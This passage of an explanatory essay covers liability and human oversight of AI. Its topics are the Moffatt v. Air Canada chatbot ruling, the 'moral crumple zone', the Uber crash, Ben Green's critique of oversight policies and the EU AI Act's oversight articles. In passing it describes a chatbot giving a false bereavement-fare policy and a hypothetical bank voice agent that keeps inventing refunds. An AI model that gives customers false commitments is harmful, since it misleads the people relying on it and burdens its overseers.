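Ordinary civil law can still make a company pay for a false statement. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

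In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

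Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The result did not depend on whether an employee could have stopped the answer in time. This seems right, since otherwise a company could reduce its liability by making its AI too fast to supervise. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it would not settle every similar case. Moffatt had spent money because of the chatbot's answer, whereas the bank's customer spent nothing because of the promised refund, so he might need a different legal argument, perhaps one based on his contract or consumer law.

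The EU's revised product liability directive goes further for physical and psychological injury. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the $35.

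### Blaming the nearest human

The bank may owe its customer money and still blame the supervisor. The bank's records would show that the call was on her screen and that she did nothing, but they might not show that she had five other calls to follow and only a few seconds to notice the false promise.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

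One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but automation had also left pilots with little practice at this kind of flying and handed over control at the worst moment. The EDPS quotes Elish's conclusion that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

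A harder case is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. According to the EDPS, American investigators found that the driver was too distracted to act in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to keep her attentive. She deserved some of the blame, but a company that relies on one person to watch a car that nearly always drives well should expect that person's attention to lapse.

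The bank's supervisor has a much better excuse than the Uber driver. She was doing her job, and on Sterz and colleagues' account she can't be fully responsible for an error she had neither the power to prevent nor the information to recognise. If anyone at the bank is to blame, the managers are better candidates, because they had weeks to think about giving her six calls and not connecting the monitor to the payment log.

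Organisations can make this kind of scapegoating less likely. The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause after each failure and reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make the overseers' training obsolete. For the late-fee call, the bank would also need to record what was on the supervisor's screen and how many calls she had, not just that she didn't intervene.

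### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting a system's errors and deciding when to override it. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people overseeing them.

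Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Officially, a person supervised every classification, which would have made the system easier to defend.

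Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. To gather evidence of effective oversight for a voice agent, a bank could plant errors in calls and measure how many its supervisors catch. If supervisors monitoring 20 calls each caught only a third of the errors, the bank could not cite their supervision as a reason to deploy the agent.

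The main reply is that oversight rules give someone the duty and the power to stop a system's use. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to decide not to use the system. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A supervisor who finds that an agent keeps inventing refunds can't catch each one, but she could use a rule like this to get the agent taken offline, even if her manager would otherwise tell her to carry on.

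This reply is strongest for faults that repeat, because the supervisor has time to notice them. It is weaker where stopping the system would cost her employer money, because a legal power to stop it does little good if she is reluctant to use it. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Those who saw AI recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

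Green's proposal and the AI Act are compatible in principle. A regulator could interpret "effectively overseen" as requiring a company to show, through tests, how many errors its overseers catch at their planned workload. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks currently contain little on whether people can realistically do what the rules expect. The EDPS checklist partly fills this gap with recommendations that organisations measure how often overseers detect errors and avoid putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to prevent harm.
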